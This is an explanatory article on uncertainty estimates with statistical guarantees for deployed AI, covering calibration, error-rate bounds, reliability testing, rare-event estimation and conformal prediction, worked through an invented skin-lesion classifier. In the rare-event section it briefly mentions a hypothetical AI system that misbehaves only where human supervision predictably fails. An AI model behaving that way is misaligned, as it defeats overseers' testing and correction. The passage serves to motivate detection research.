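# Uncertainty estimates with provable guarantees for deployed AI systems

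## What a guarantee about uncertainty says

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning and statistics that studies how likely a model's outputs are to be wrong. Its methods give each prediction a probability, a range of values, or a set of possible answers. Most of these methods are supported only by experiments, so they may not work on new data, such as data from another hospital. A smaller group comes with a guarantee, which is a proof that some measure of error stays below a stated level if stated assumptions hold.

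Engineers want such statements most where a wrong output can injure someone. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda for physical systems that contain machine learning, lists two research gaps concerning uncertainty. Gap 6 is the lack of a general way to represent uncertainty over complex predictions. A probability or a set of labels is enough when the system predicts a single label, but a medical imaging system may have to predict the position, surface and volume of a tumour, and a self-driving car the future path of every cyclist and pedestrian nearby. Engineers seem to need a new representation for each such problem. Gap 7 is the lack of a general way to calibrate those representations, which means adjusting them until the stated uncertainty matches what happens after release. Engineers currently calibrate uncertainty for complex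 outputs ad hoc.

Simple outputs are therefore the best place to start. The running example from here on is an invented skin clinic. Its image classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into five diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, benign mole, seborrhoeic keratosis and dermatofibroma. It will classify 100,000 cases a year. The clinic also has 1,000 photographs with confirmed diagnoses that the developers did not use in training. The manager wants to know how often the classifier will be wrong and which patients a dermatologist should see.

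### Where a confidence score comes from

For each photograph, the network computes five raw numbers, one per diagnosis. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each number and divides the results by their sum, which yields five positive scores that add up to one. If the raw numbers are 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0, the top score is 82%. Doubling all five raises the top score to 98%, but the order of the diagnoses stays the same, so the classifier makes the same mistakes. Softmax does not ensure that either score matches how often the classifier is right.

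Training does not supply the tie either. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) explains that developers train a classifier to produce accurate outputs, which discourages confident mistakes only to some extent. It adds that the scores must sum to one over the available answers, which leaves no room for "none of the above". A postcode reader shown a squashed insect must still divide 100% among ten digits. The same problem occurs with real skin images. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026), a classifier for four diagnoses was given 362 images of other conditions. Its top score separated these from ordinary cases no better than chance.

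A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event occurs among cases given that probability. If a lesion classifier is calibrated, it is correct on 80% of the lesions it scores at 80%. Raw scores can be too high or too low. In 2017, researchers found that the image networks of the time were overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer networks were underconfident on familiar kinds of images, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older network (86.2% against 81.8%), but the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 9.4 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the older network. So users cannot make scores reliable just by lowering them all slightly.

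### Two kinds of uncertainty

A low score may come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity that more training data would not remove. For example, two lesions can look the same in a photograph, and experts disagree about the diagnosis. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulated nine dermatologists for each image in a public skin collection and set their average agreement with the consensus at 75%, to match earlier work. At that level of disagreement, even an ideal classifier would have to spread its probability over several diagnoses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more or better data could provide, as when the training set has only three dermatofibromas.

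The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one measures. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a coin toss, which is aleatoric to someone who cannot observe the throw, though someone who measures the throw can reduce the uncertainty by learning the physics. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping it altogether.

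The words "or better" in the definition of epistemic uncertainty matter because more data of the same kind may not reduce it. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small example. All training data come from situation 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. In situation 1, the label equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, which has no effect in situation 0. After a million more examples from situation 0, the label in situation 1 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a single example from situation 1 reveals it. Similarly, another 50,000 images from the same camera may not reduce the clinic's uncertainty about a different camera.

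### Ensembles and approximate Bayes

Two popular families of methods aim at epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for one task, usually with different random starting points. Where the models disagree, users take the uncertainty to be high. This often works, but it fails when all the models miss the same thing. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. They then made the floor slippery. The error in the predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual size, while the disagreement fell by about a quarter. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised the disagreement more than any change in friction did. None of the three models took into account how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so their predictions did not diverge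 when the floor became slippery.

Models from different developers can share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, unless there is reason to think their errors are independent.

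The Bayesian approach is more principled. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the network's weights, and updates it on the training data to obtain a posterior distribution. Predictions average over the posterior, so weights that fit the data equally well but give different answers widen the stated uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for any but the simplest networks. Gillis and Trappenberg point to sampling runs that serve as a reference but take a great deal of computation, and the faster approximations often differ substantially from them. One common shortcut, variational inference, fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and tends to make it too narrow. *Bend to Mend* (2025) notes that, as a result, a nominal 90% interval may contain the true value less than 90% of the time. Even with the exact posterior, the share of 90% intervals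 that contain the true value in repeated use approaches 90% only under certain conditions, and only as the data grow.

### Calibration data and the assumption behind them

All these methods lack a check against outcomes. Calibration data, such as the clinic's 1,000 photographs, are labelled cases kept out of training and used to set thresholds or correct confidence scores. They have to stay out of training because a network can partly memorise its training images, and its scores on those images would make it look better than it is.

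Most statistical guarantees extend a result from the 1,000 old cases to a new one by assuming exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and new cases would not change their joint probability. If the 1,000 photographs were shuffled together with one of tomorrow's first patient, and nobody could tell from the images and diagnoses which case came last, then that patient would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the hardest case and about a 10% chance of being among the hardest tenth. Independent draws from one population satisfy the assumption. It fails if the calibration photographs came only from patients sent for biopsy but the new patients include others.

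Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used for calibration and the cases met in use. Shakir and colleagues measured its effect by moving their classifier from images taken mostly with dermatoscopes (magnifying skin cameras) to a collection of smartphone photographs. Accuracy fell from 82% to 66%, and the average gap between raw confidence and accuracy grew from 6.1 to 21.1 percentage points. Answer sets meant to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time did so 90.4% of the time on the original kind of image and 84.2% on the phone images. The collections differed in diagnoses as well as cameras, with basal cell carcinoma making up 5% of the first and 61% of the second.

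Rudner and Toner conclude that the applications where people most want help with uncertainty are the ones that violate the assumption behind this type of guarantee. That seems too strong for the clinic, where many errors will fall on ordinary but ambiguous lesions, though it is fair for any new kind of case.

### The five parts of a guarantee

Suppose the clinic's engineer writes down two statements about the classifier.

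- **Statement A:** the prediction set contains the right diagnosis with probability at least 90%.
- **Statement B:** with 95% confidence, at least 90% of the diagnoses that the classifier gives without a doctor are right.

A prediction set is a set of possible answers, given instead of a single answer and meant to include the correct one. Its coverage is the share of cases in which it does. Both statements would appear in a brochure as "90%", but they differ in every part of a guarantee.

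| Part | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Coverage of the prediction sets | Selective risk: the error rate among the cases that the classifier answers |
| Averaged over | All cases and all possible calibration sets | Answered cases only, with the one threshold in use |
| Confidence level | None stated separately | 95% |
| Assumptions | Exchangeability | Independent draws from the population that the clinic will see |
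| Data used | All 1,000 calibration cases | Only the calibration cases that the classifier answers, say 600 |

In a year, Statement A allows about 10,000 patients whose set lacks the right diagnosis. If the classifier answers 60% of cases, Statement B allows 6,000 wrong answers among 60,000, and the other 40,000 patients go to a dermatologist. Neither statement is better in general, because A limits errors across all patients, while B limits them only among the cases the classifier answers.

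The averaging is the easiest part to overlook. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, writes the usual coverage guarantee as

$$P_{X,Y,D}\{Y \in \Gamma(X)\} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where *X* is the new image, *Y* its right diagnosis, *D* the calibration data, Γ(*X*) the prediction set and α the tolerated miss rate. The subscripts show that the probability runs over all three. This is a marginal guarantee. If melanomas make up 4% of cases, the sets could miss every one of them and coverage could still be 96%.

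Averaging over *D* causes a different problem because the clinic calibrates only once, and its coverage may fall below the average. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue with a 90% target. With calibration sets of ten cases, average coverage was above 90%, as the theory guarantees, but 19% of the individual sets gave less than 85%. That shortfall disappeared at 200 cases. Smaller shortfalls can persist with larger calibration sets. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), about 46% of predictors with 100 calibration cases covered less than the 90% target, and about 10% covered less than 86%.

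A calibration-conditional guarantee deals with this by adding a confidence level for the one calibration set actually used. Colombo gives a simple form for *n* calibration cases and any margin γ:

$$P_D\big[\,P_{X,Y}\{Y \in \Gamma(X) \mid D\} \ge 1-\alpha-\gamma\,\big] \ge 1-e^{-2n\gamma^2}$$

With 1,000 cases, a 90% target and 95% confidence, γ is about 0.039, so the clinic can promise 86.1% coverage. A sharper binomial formula, which Kladny and colleagues use, raises this to about 88.4%. To promise a full 90% with 95% confidence, the engineer would have to aim for roughly 91.5%. With 100 cases, the engineer would have to aim for 95%, which would make the sets larger.

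### Sampled data, a prior, or a proof

Guarantees also differ in what justifies them. A statistical guarantee relies on how the cases were sampled. Suppose 30 of the calibration cases are melanomas and the classifier recognises all 30. If it missed 10% or more of melanomas, the probability of recognising all 30 would be at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So the engineer can state with 96% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. The 96% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated samples.

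A Bayesian guarantee depends on a prior, here a probability distribution over possible miss rates. If every miss rate is equally plausible beforehand, the 30 successes make it 96% probable that the true rate is below 10%. This is closer to what the manager asked. But a more pessimistic prior, centred on a miss rate of 20% and given the weight of ten earlier cases, lowers that probability to 91% on the same evidence, so someone has to justify the choice of prior.

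Formal guarantees are proofs about the model's computation, so they need no sample. For instance, a proof might show that changing the brightness of any pixels in a given photograph by up to 1% would not alter the diagnosis. Such a proof covers every image in that range, but it does not show that the original diagnosis was right. According to the National Academies, verification methods are also orders of magnitude away from handling models as large as those now used for perception. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view of formal methods in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* and settle on statistical guarantees as the achievable kind.

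### Three meanings of "efficient"

Papers in this field often call a method efficient, which can mean three things. The first is that it needs few labeled cases. Labels can be expensive. Each of the clinic's 1,000 cases needed a confirmed diagnosis, which costs far more than the photograph. Temperature scaling needs few labels because it tunes only one constant and divides all the raw numbers by it. This undoes the kind of doubling described earlier and improves the scores, but it provides no guarantee about them.

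Efficiency can also mean using little computation. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. A common variant of conformal prediction, the standard way to build prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, needs only one trained model.

The third sense is informative output, and here a valid guarantee can be worthless. A set that lists all five possible diagnoses always contains the right one but gives the doctor no information. A method could even reach exactly 90% coverage without using the photographs, by giving a random 90% of patients the full list and the rest an empty set. More generally, *CLEAR* (2025) points out that a method can have perfect average coverage and still rank cases by uncertainty in an arbitrary order. Real methods tend to produce sets that are partly informative. On a standard test with ten kinds of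 objects and a 95% target, the methods that Colombo compared returned about five to seven of the ten labels per image. With four diagnoses and a 90% target, Shakir and colleagues got sets averaging 1.6 diagnoses on the original kind of image, and half of the sets contained only one.

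## Bounding how often a system fails, and the test data this takes

The clinic manager first asked how often the classifier will be wrong. The engineer can answer that with a guarantee by using a random test sample. Nobody has tuned anything on the 1,000 held-out photographs yet, so the engineer can run the classifier on all of them and count the mistakes. Suppose it makes 50. The observed error rate is 5%, but the classifier might have made 40 or 60 mistakes on a different 1,000 patients. The engineer therefore needs an upper bound on the true error rate, with a stated confidence such as 95%.

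### The exact binomial bound

Let *p* be the true error rate, *n* the number of test cases and *K* the number of errors. If the cases are independent draws from the population that the clinic will see, *K* follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at most *k* errors is

$$P_p(K \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

For a fixed *k*, this probability falls as *p* rises. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of *p* at which the probability equals 5%. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the bound is about 6.3%. A classifier with that true error rate would average 63 errors per 1,000 cases and make 50 or fewer in only 5% of samples.

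The bound is wrong only when it is below the true error rate. This happens only when the sample contains so few errors that, at the true rate, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is under 5%. Such samples occur less than 5% of the time in total, so the bound holds at least 95% of the time. This argument uses no approximation and works for any sample size.

### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's bound is looser but has a simple formula. It starts from Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level *a* with probability at most its mean divided by *a*. Applied to an exponential, this gives, for any positive *s* and *t*,

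$$P\left(p - \tfrac{K}{n} \ge t\right) \le e^{-snt}\; E\left[e^{s(np-K)}\right]$$

Because the cases are independent, the expectation splits into *n* factors, one per case. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ for any outcome between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most $e^{-snt+ns^2/8}$, which is smallest at *s* = 4*t*, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to the tolerated risk δ and solving for *t* yields, with confidence 1 − δ,

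$$p \le \frac{K}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the clinic, the square root in Hoeffding's bound is 0.039, the same margin as in Colombo's bound on coverage, and the upper bound on the error rate is 8.9%. Over a year of 100,000 patients, the engineer could promise that the expected number of errors is at most about 8,900 using Hoeffding's bound, or 6,300 using the binomial bound on the same test results.

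The gap arises because Hoeffding's factor must cover the worst case, an error rate near 50%, where counts vary most. There is little reason to use it for plain error counts, but it is useful when outcomes are graded, for example if the clinic scores each mistake from 0 (harmless) to 1 (a missed melanoma) and wants to bound the average harm.

### The rule of three

If the test produces no errors, the binomial sum has only one term, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The table uses this rule to show roughly how many test cases an engineer needs to support a given claim with 95% confidence.

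| Claimed error rate | Binomial, no errors | Binomial, one error | Binomial, two errors | Hoeffding, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 1.5 trillion |

A test can allow for one or two errors if it is planned with more cases from the start. The main obstacle is the claimed failure rate, which is so low that supporting it would take three million cases with confirmed diagnoses and no misclassifications. The clinic would need thirty years to see that many patients.

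### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Engineers met this obstacle long before neural networks became common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Ten copies running in parallel would take 114,155 years on average to produce the first failure, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

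Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the testing time enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli studied data from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without failure should give the next *t* hours a chance of

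$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of passing without failure. That is a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again. A median time to failure of 10⁹ hours therefore takes 10⁹ hours of faultless testing. A developer's good record adds less than one might hope. By a similar calculation, after ten successful projects out of ten, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or 92%.

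One way to shorten testing is to run it faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days. The clinic's classifier is also quick to run, but every test case needs a confirmed diagnosis. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The question then is whether the test equipment and the source of the right answers can be trusted. If 1 in 200 of the clinic's confirmed diagnoses were wrong, even a perfect classifier would appear to fail 1 time in 200, and no number of photographs would support a claim of a 1 in 1,000 failure rate.

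Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can feasibly gather. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

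Redundancy can make system failure much rarer if the redundant programs fail independently, but no feasible test can establish that they do. Suppose three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. For programs that run once per second, Butler and Finelli then put the chance of system failure in an hour at about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1%. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show none. Where researchers could measure joint failures, they found more than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The same caution applies to a vote among neural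 networks.

### Matching the test to actual use

All these bounds concern the population from which the test cases came. The operational profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs in use. Bensalem and colleagues use it to define the error rate as

$$\sum_{x} O(x)\, \mathbf{1}\{\text{the model is wrong on } x\}$$

where *O*(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x* and the indicator **1** equals one for an error and zero otherwise. The same classifier thus has different error rates in different clinics. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software in 1993, and saw no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

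If only the mix of situations differs, reweighting can correct for it. Suppose 500 of the clinic's photographs came from dermatoscopes, with 10 errors, and 500 came from phones, with 40 errors. The total is still 50 errors in 1,000. But if 80% of next year's photographs will come from phones, the expected error rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 8% = 6.8%, which is above the earlier upper bound of 6.3%.

To get a valid bound, the engineer computes a 97.5% binomial bound for each camera type, which gives 3.6% and 10.7%. Both bounds hold at once with at least 95% confidence, and weighting them by 0.2 and 0.8 gives an overall bound of 9.3%. This assumes that the forecast mix is right and that the photographs of each type resemble future ones of that type. A situation with no test cases has an upper bound of 100%, so if it makes up 1% of use, it adds one percentage point to the overall bound. Engineers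 can update both the mix and the error rates once the system is running.

Choosing which test cases to label can reduce the number of labels needed. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points to two methods that use information from the model to make this choice. One of them gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, meaning one that is right on average, but this does not by itself provide an upper bound on how often the system fails.

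### How good bounds go wrong

A common mistake is to choose the best of many models on the test data and then report its score as if it were the only one tested. Suppose a supplier offers 100 classifiers, all with a true error rate of 6%. If their errors on the 1,000 photographs are unrelated, the classifier with the fewest errors will make only about 41. The ordinary 95% upper bound on the error rate, given 41 errors, is 5.3%, which is below the true rate.

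The engineer can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk among the 100 models. Hoeffding's margin then grows from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points, a modest increase for so many candidates. Testing the winner on a fresh test set avoids the increase. Thresholds chosen on the test data also need either this correction or a fresh test set.

Reusing a test set is harder to correct for, because each new model depends on how the previous one scored. If developers learn only "pass" or "fail" in each of ten rounds, they can end up with at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different final models, and dividing the risk among them gives a margin of 7.0 points. If they look at the misclassified photographs and retrain to fix them, they can't count the possible models this way. It is safer to hold back some test data until development is finished. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar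 and Liu (2026) ran their new estimation method on four kinds of text while developing it, and used the other four only after finalising it.

Dependent cases make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose the 1,000 photographs show only 200 patients, five photographs each, and the classifier gets either all or none of a patient's photographs right. The test then contains 10 errors in 200 independent cases, and the upper bound is 8.3% instead of 6.3%. Usually the photographs of one patient are only partly alike, so the correct bound lies between these two figures, but counting patients instead of photographs is simple and safe.

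### Conservative Bayesian inference

An engineer who wants to claim more than the test data alone support has to add an assumption. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed, that assumption is a limited prior belief. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior probability distribution over failure rates, which is hard to justify. In the conservative version, the engineer specifies only one or two facts about that distribution and assumes the worst case for the rest.

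Consider the conventional program that files each diagnosis under the right patient. Suppose reviews and proofs make its engineers 95% confident that it contains no faults, and it has handled 10,000 cases without failure. Let θ be the 95%, *n* the cases already handled and *m* the cases to come. If the program does have a fault, and the fault causes failures at rate *q*, the chance of *m* more cases without failure is

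$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{n+m}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{n}}$$

The worst case puts all the remaining 5% of belief on the single value of *q* that makes this fraction smallest. For the next 100,000 cases, that value is about 1 failure in 41,000, which is low enough for the system to pass the test but high enough for it to fail within the year. Even so, the chance of a year without failures is at least 96.4%. With no prior belief, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give about 9%.

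Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, summarise the effect as a tenfold gain: after *n* hours without failure, and with strong prior assurance, one can expect another 10*n*. They suggest repeating the step, so that if a new system needs 100,000 failure-free hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, and the first year's operation then supports a claim about the second. The arithmetic is sound, but most of the confidence comes from the prior, as in the filing example, where the engineers were 95% confident before they ran any tests.

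The result is a proof if the prior belief is justified, but that belief is rarely justified for machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that machine learning systems may be ineligible, since nobody understands them well enough to believe they are free of faults. Bensalem and colleagues add that failures of learned models are so easy to find that perfection is implausible. The clinic's classifier has already made 50 mistakes, so the chance that it is perfect is zero.

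Dong and colleagues draw prior knowledge from the operational profile and from tests of how often small changes to an input alter the model's answer. They combine the two to derive an estimate or a confidence bound for the error rate. The bound depends on an estimated profile and on the assumption that inputs very close together have the same right answer.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

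Low-probability estimation is an attempt to use the network's internals. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has some property, given a formally specified distribution of inputs, even when that probability is too small to find by random sampling. Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one to four layers, which are smaller than today's language models but similar in design. They estimated the probability that a model ranks one particular token (a word or part of a word) highest. For comparison, they ran each model on about 4 billion random inputs, which let them measure probabilities down to 10⁻⁹.

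One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution in which the event is more common and weights each one by its original probability divided by its new one. An input made 1,000 times more likely counts a thousandth as much. The estimate is right on average, but it is zero when no sampled input triggers the event, which Parulekar and Liu saw happen often for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling can give a proved bound if someone can show in advance that no weight exceeds a known maximum, but otherwise it gives only an estimate.

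Quadratic logit decomposition, also from Wu and Hilton, avoids the search. It splits each set of internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder. It then combines each of the first parts with every remainder, so *n* real inputs become *n*² artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent, though they may not be. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the method overestimated the rarest probabilities.

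Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. For example, a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies. The idealised algorithm is unbiased, but here it draws activations from a fitted distribution instead of the true one, so that guarantee holds only to the extent that the two distributions match. The estimates were less biased than those of the older method, quadratic logit decomposition, but more scattered, and some were far too low. The older method did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. A safety reviewer would probably prefer it for that reason, though neither method provides an upper bound.

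Angell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a language model's full answers are harmful when it is asked the same question repeatedly. For most questions, importance sampling with 1,000 answers matched plain sampling with 10,000. The method still gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

This line of work has one theorem, from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method tracks the approximate distribution of activations through a simple network, layer by layer, without running the network on any input. They prove that for wide enough networks of fixed depth, the method reaches a given average error with less computation than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports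 experiments in which relative error was sometimes under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation. But the theorem averages over networks with random weights, so it does not bound the error for any one network, and the method does not yet work for trained networks. In *AlgZoo*, the same organisation says it would consider matching random sampling on a trained model with 432 parameters a major breakthrough.

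*Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists low-probability estimation as an open problem. It describes an AI system that misbehaves only in the rare cases where human supervision will predictably fail, which ordinary tests would miss. A more basic difficulty for the clinic is that all the methods that estimate over inputs need a formal description of the input distribution, and nobody has one for photographs of next year's patients.

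## Building prediction sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

A bound on the error rate describes the clinic's patients as a group, but a dermatologist with one photograph also needs to know whether that case is doubtful. Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses, called a prediction set, which is usually small when the classifier's scores clearly favour one diagnosis and larger when they don't. The engineer chooses in advance how often the sets should contain the correct diagnosis, which is called the coverage. If the cases are exchangeable, the sets reach that coverage with any classifier, even an inaccurate one.

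### Split conformal prediction in four steps

In split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, the engineer divides the labelled data into one part for training and another for calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) sets out the steps, which are applied below to the clinic with *n* = 1,000 calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate α of 10%.

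1. Choose a score that is high when a diagnosis fits an image badly. The simplest is one minus the softmax score of that diagnosis.
2. Compute the score of the right diagnosis for each calibration photograph and sort the 1,000 results from smallest to largest.
3. Find the threshold, which is the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score.
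4. For a new photograph, compute the scores of all five diagnoses and put every diagnosis at or below the threshold into the set.

Suppose the 901st smallest score is 0.40. A diagnosis then needs a softmax score of at least 60% to enter the set. An easy image, with 96% for benign mole, gets a set containing only that diagnosis. A hard image has 46% for melanoma, 32% for benign mole, 17% for seborrhoeic keratosis, 3% for basal cell carcinoma and 2% for dermatofibroma. None of these reaches 60%, so the set is empty.

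The empty set results from the 90% coverage target, not a malfunction. The classifier was right on 950 of the 1,000 photographs, so its top answer alone covers about 95% of patients. Coverage can only fall to 90% if some patients get no diagnosis. Engineers can add the top answer to any empty set, which never lowers coverage.

A target of 99% is more useful here. The rank becomes ⌈1,001 × 0.99⌉ = 991. If the 991st smallest score is 0.92, the set includes every diagnosis with a softmax score of at least 8%. The easy image still gets a single diagnosis, and the hard image gets melanoma, benign mole and seborrhoeic keratosis.

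### Why the coverage holds

To prove the guarantee, let *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ be the calibration scores, and let *s*ₙ₊₁ be the unknown score of the new patient's right diagnosis. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. The same fixed classifier produces all the scores, so if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1.

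Write *k* for the rank in step 3. The new score is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank among all *n* + 1 scores is at most *k*. Hence

$$P\{Y \in \Gamma(X)\} = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Rounding up adds less than 1/(*n* + 1) to the coverage, so coverage is also only slightly above the target. For the clinic it is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. If some scores are equal, coverage can be higher but not lower.

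The extra one in *n* + 1 stands for the new patient. Without it, the engineer would use the 900th score and get 89.9%. The correction matters more when there is little data. With eight calibration cases and a 90% target, step 3 requires the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so every set must list all five diagnoses.

The coverage guarantee holds however accurate the classifier is, so a supplier who reports only that its sets reach 90% coverage has said nothing about the quality of its model. A buyer also needs to know how large the sets are and whether the large ones occur on the hard cases.

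### Choosing the score

Set size depends largely on the choice of score. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover easy types of cases too often and hard ones too rarely.

Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem with a score that uses the whole list of softmax scores. To score a diagnosis, the engineer ranks all the diagnoses from most to least likely and adds up their softmax scores, down to and including that diagnosis. On the hard image, the total is 46% for melanoma, 78% for benign mole and 95% for seborrhoeic keratosis. The threshold again comes from the ranked scores of the 1,000 calibration cases, because softmax scores are not true probabilities. If they were, the engineer could just list diagnoses until the total passed 90%. A refinement called RAPS adds a penalty for unlikely labels, which keeps the sets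 smaller when there are many possible answers.

When the answer is a number, such as the thickness of a lesion in millimetres, the prediction set is usually an interval. The simplest score is the absolute error. If the 901st smallest error is 0.5 mm, every patient's interval is the predicted thickness plus or minus 0.5 mm, however easy or hard the lesion is to judge.

Conformalized quantile regression gives intervals of different widths. Developers train a model to predict two values for each image: a low one, which the true thickness should fall below 5% of the time, and a high one, which it should exceed 5% of the time. For the high value, training penalises each millimetre of underestimation 19 times as heavily as a millimetre of overestimation. With *l*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) for the two predictions, the score is

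$$s(x,y) = \max\{\,l(x)-y,\; y-h(x)\,\}$$

The score is positive when the true value lies outside the interval and negative when it lies inside. If the model predicts 0.4 to 1.2 mm, a true thickness of 1.5 mm scores 0.3 and one of 1.0 mm scores −0.2. If the 901st smallest calibration score is 0.1, the engineer widens every interval by 0.1 mm at each end, so this one becomes 0.3 to 1.3 mm. If that score is negative, the original intervals were too wide and the engineer narrows them.

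All these scores give the same marginal guarantee. Other variants limit the average of some graded loss instead of the share of missed answers.

### Full conformal prediction

The split version is simple, but the calibration photographs cannot also help train the classifier. Full conformal prediction uses every labelled case for both training and calibration. For a new photograph, the engineer supposes the diagnosis is melanoma, adds the photograph to the data with that label, trains the classifier on all the cases and computes all their scores. Melanoma enters the set if the new photograph's score is no higher than the threshold from the other cases. The engineer then repeats this for the other four diagnoses. When the supposed label is correct, training treats the new case like all the others, so the ranking argument still works.

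The price is computation. With five diagnoses and 100,000 patients, the clinic would have to train its classifier 500,000 times a year.

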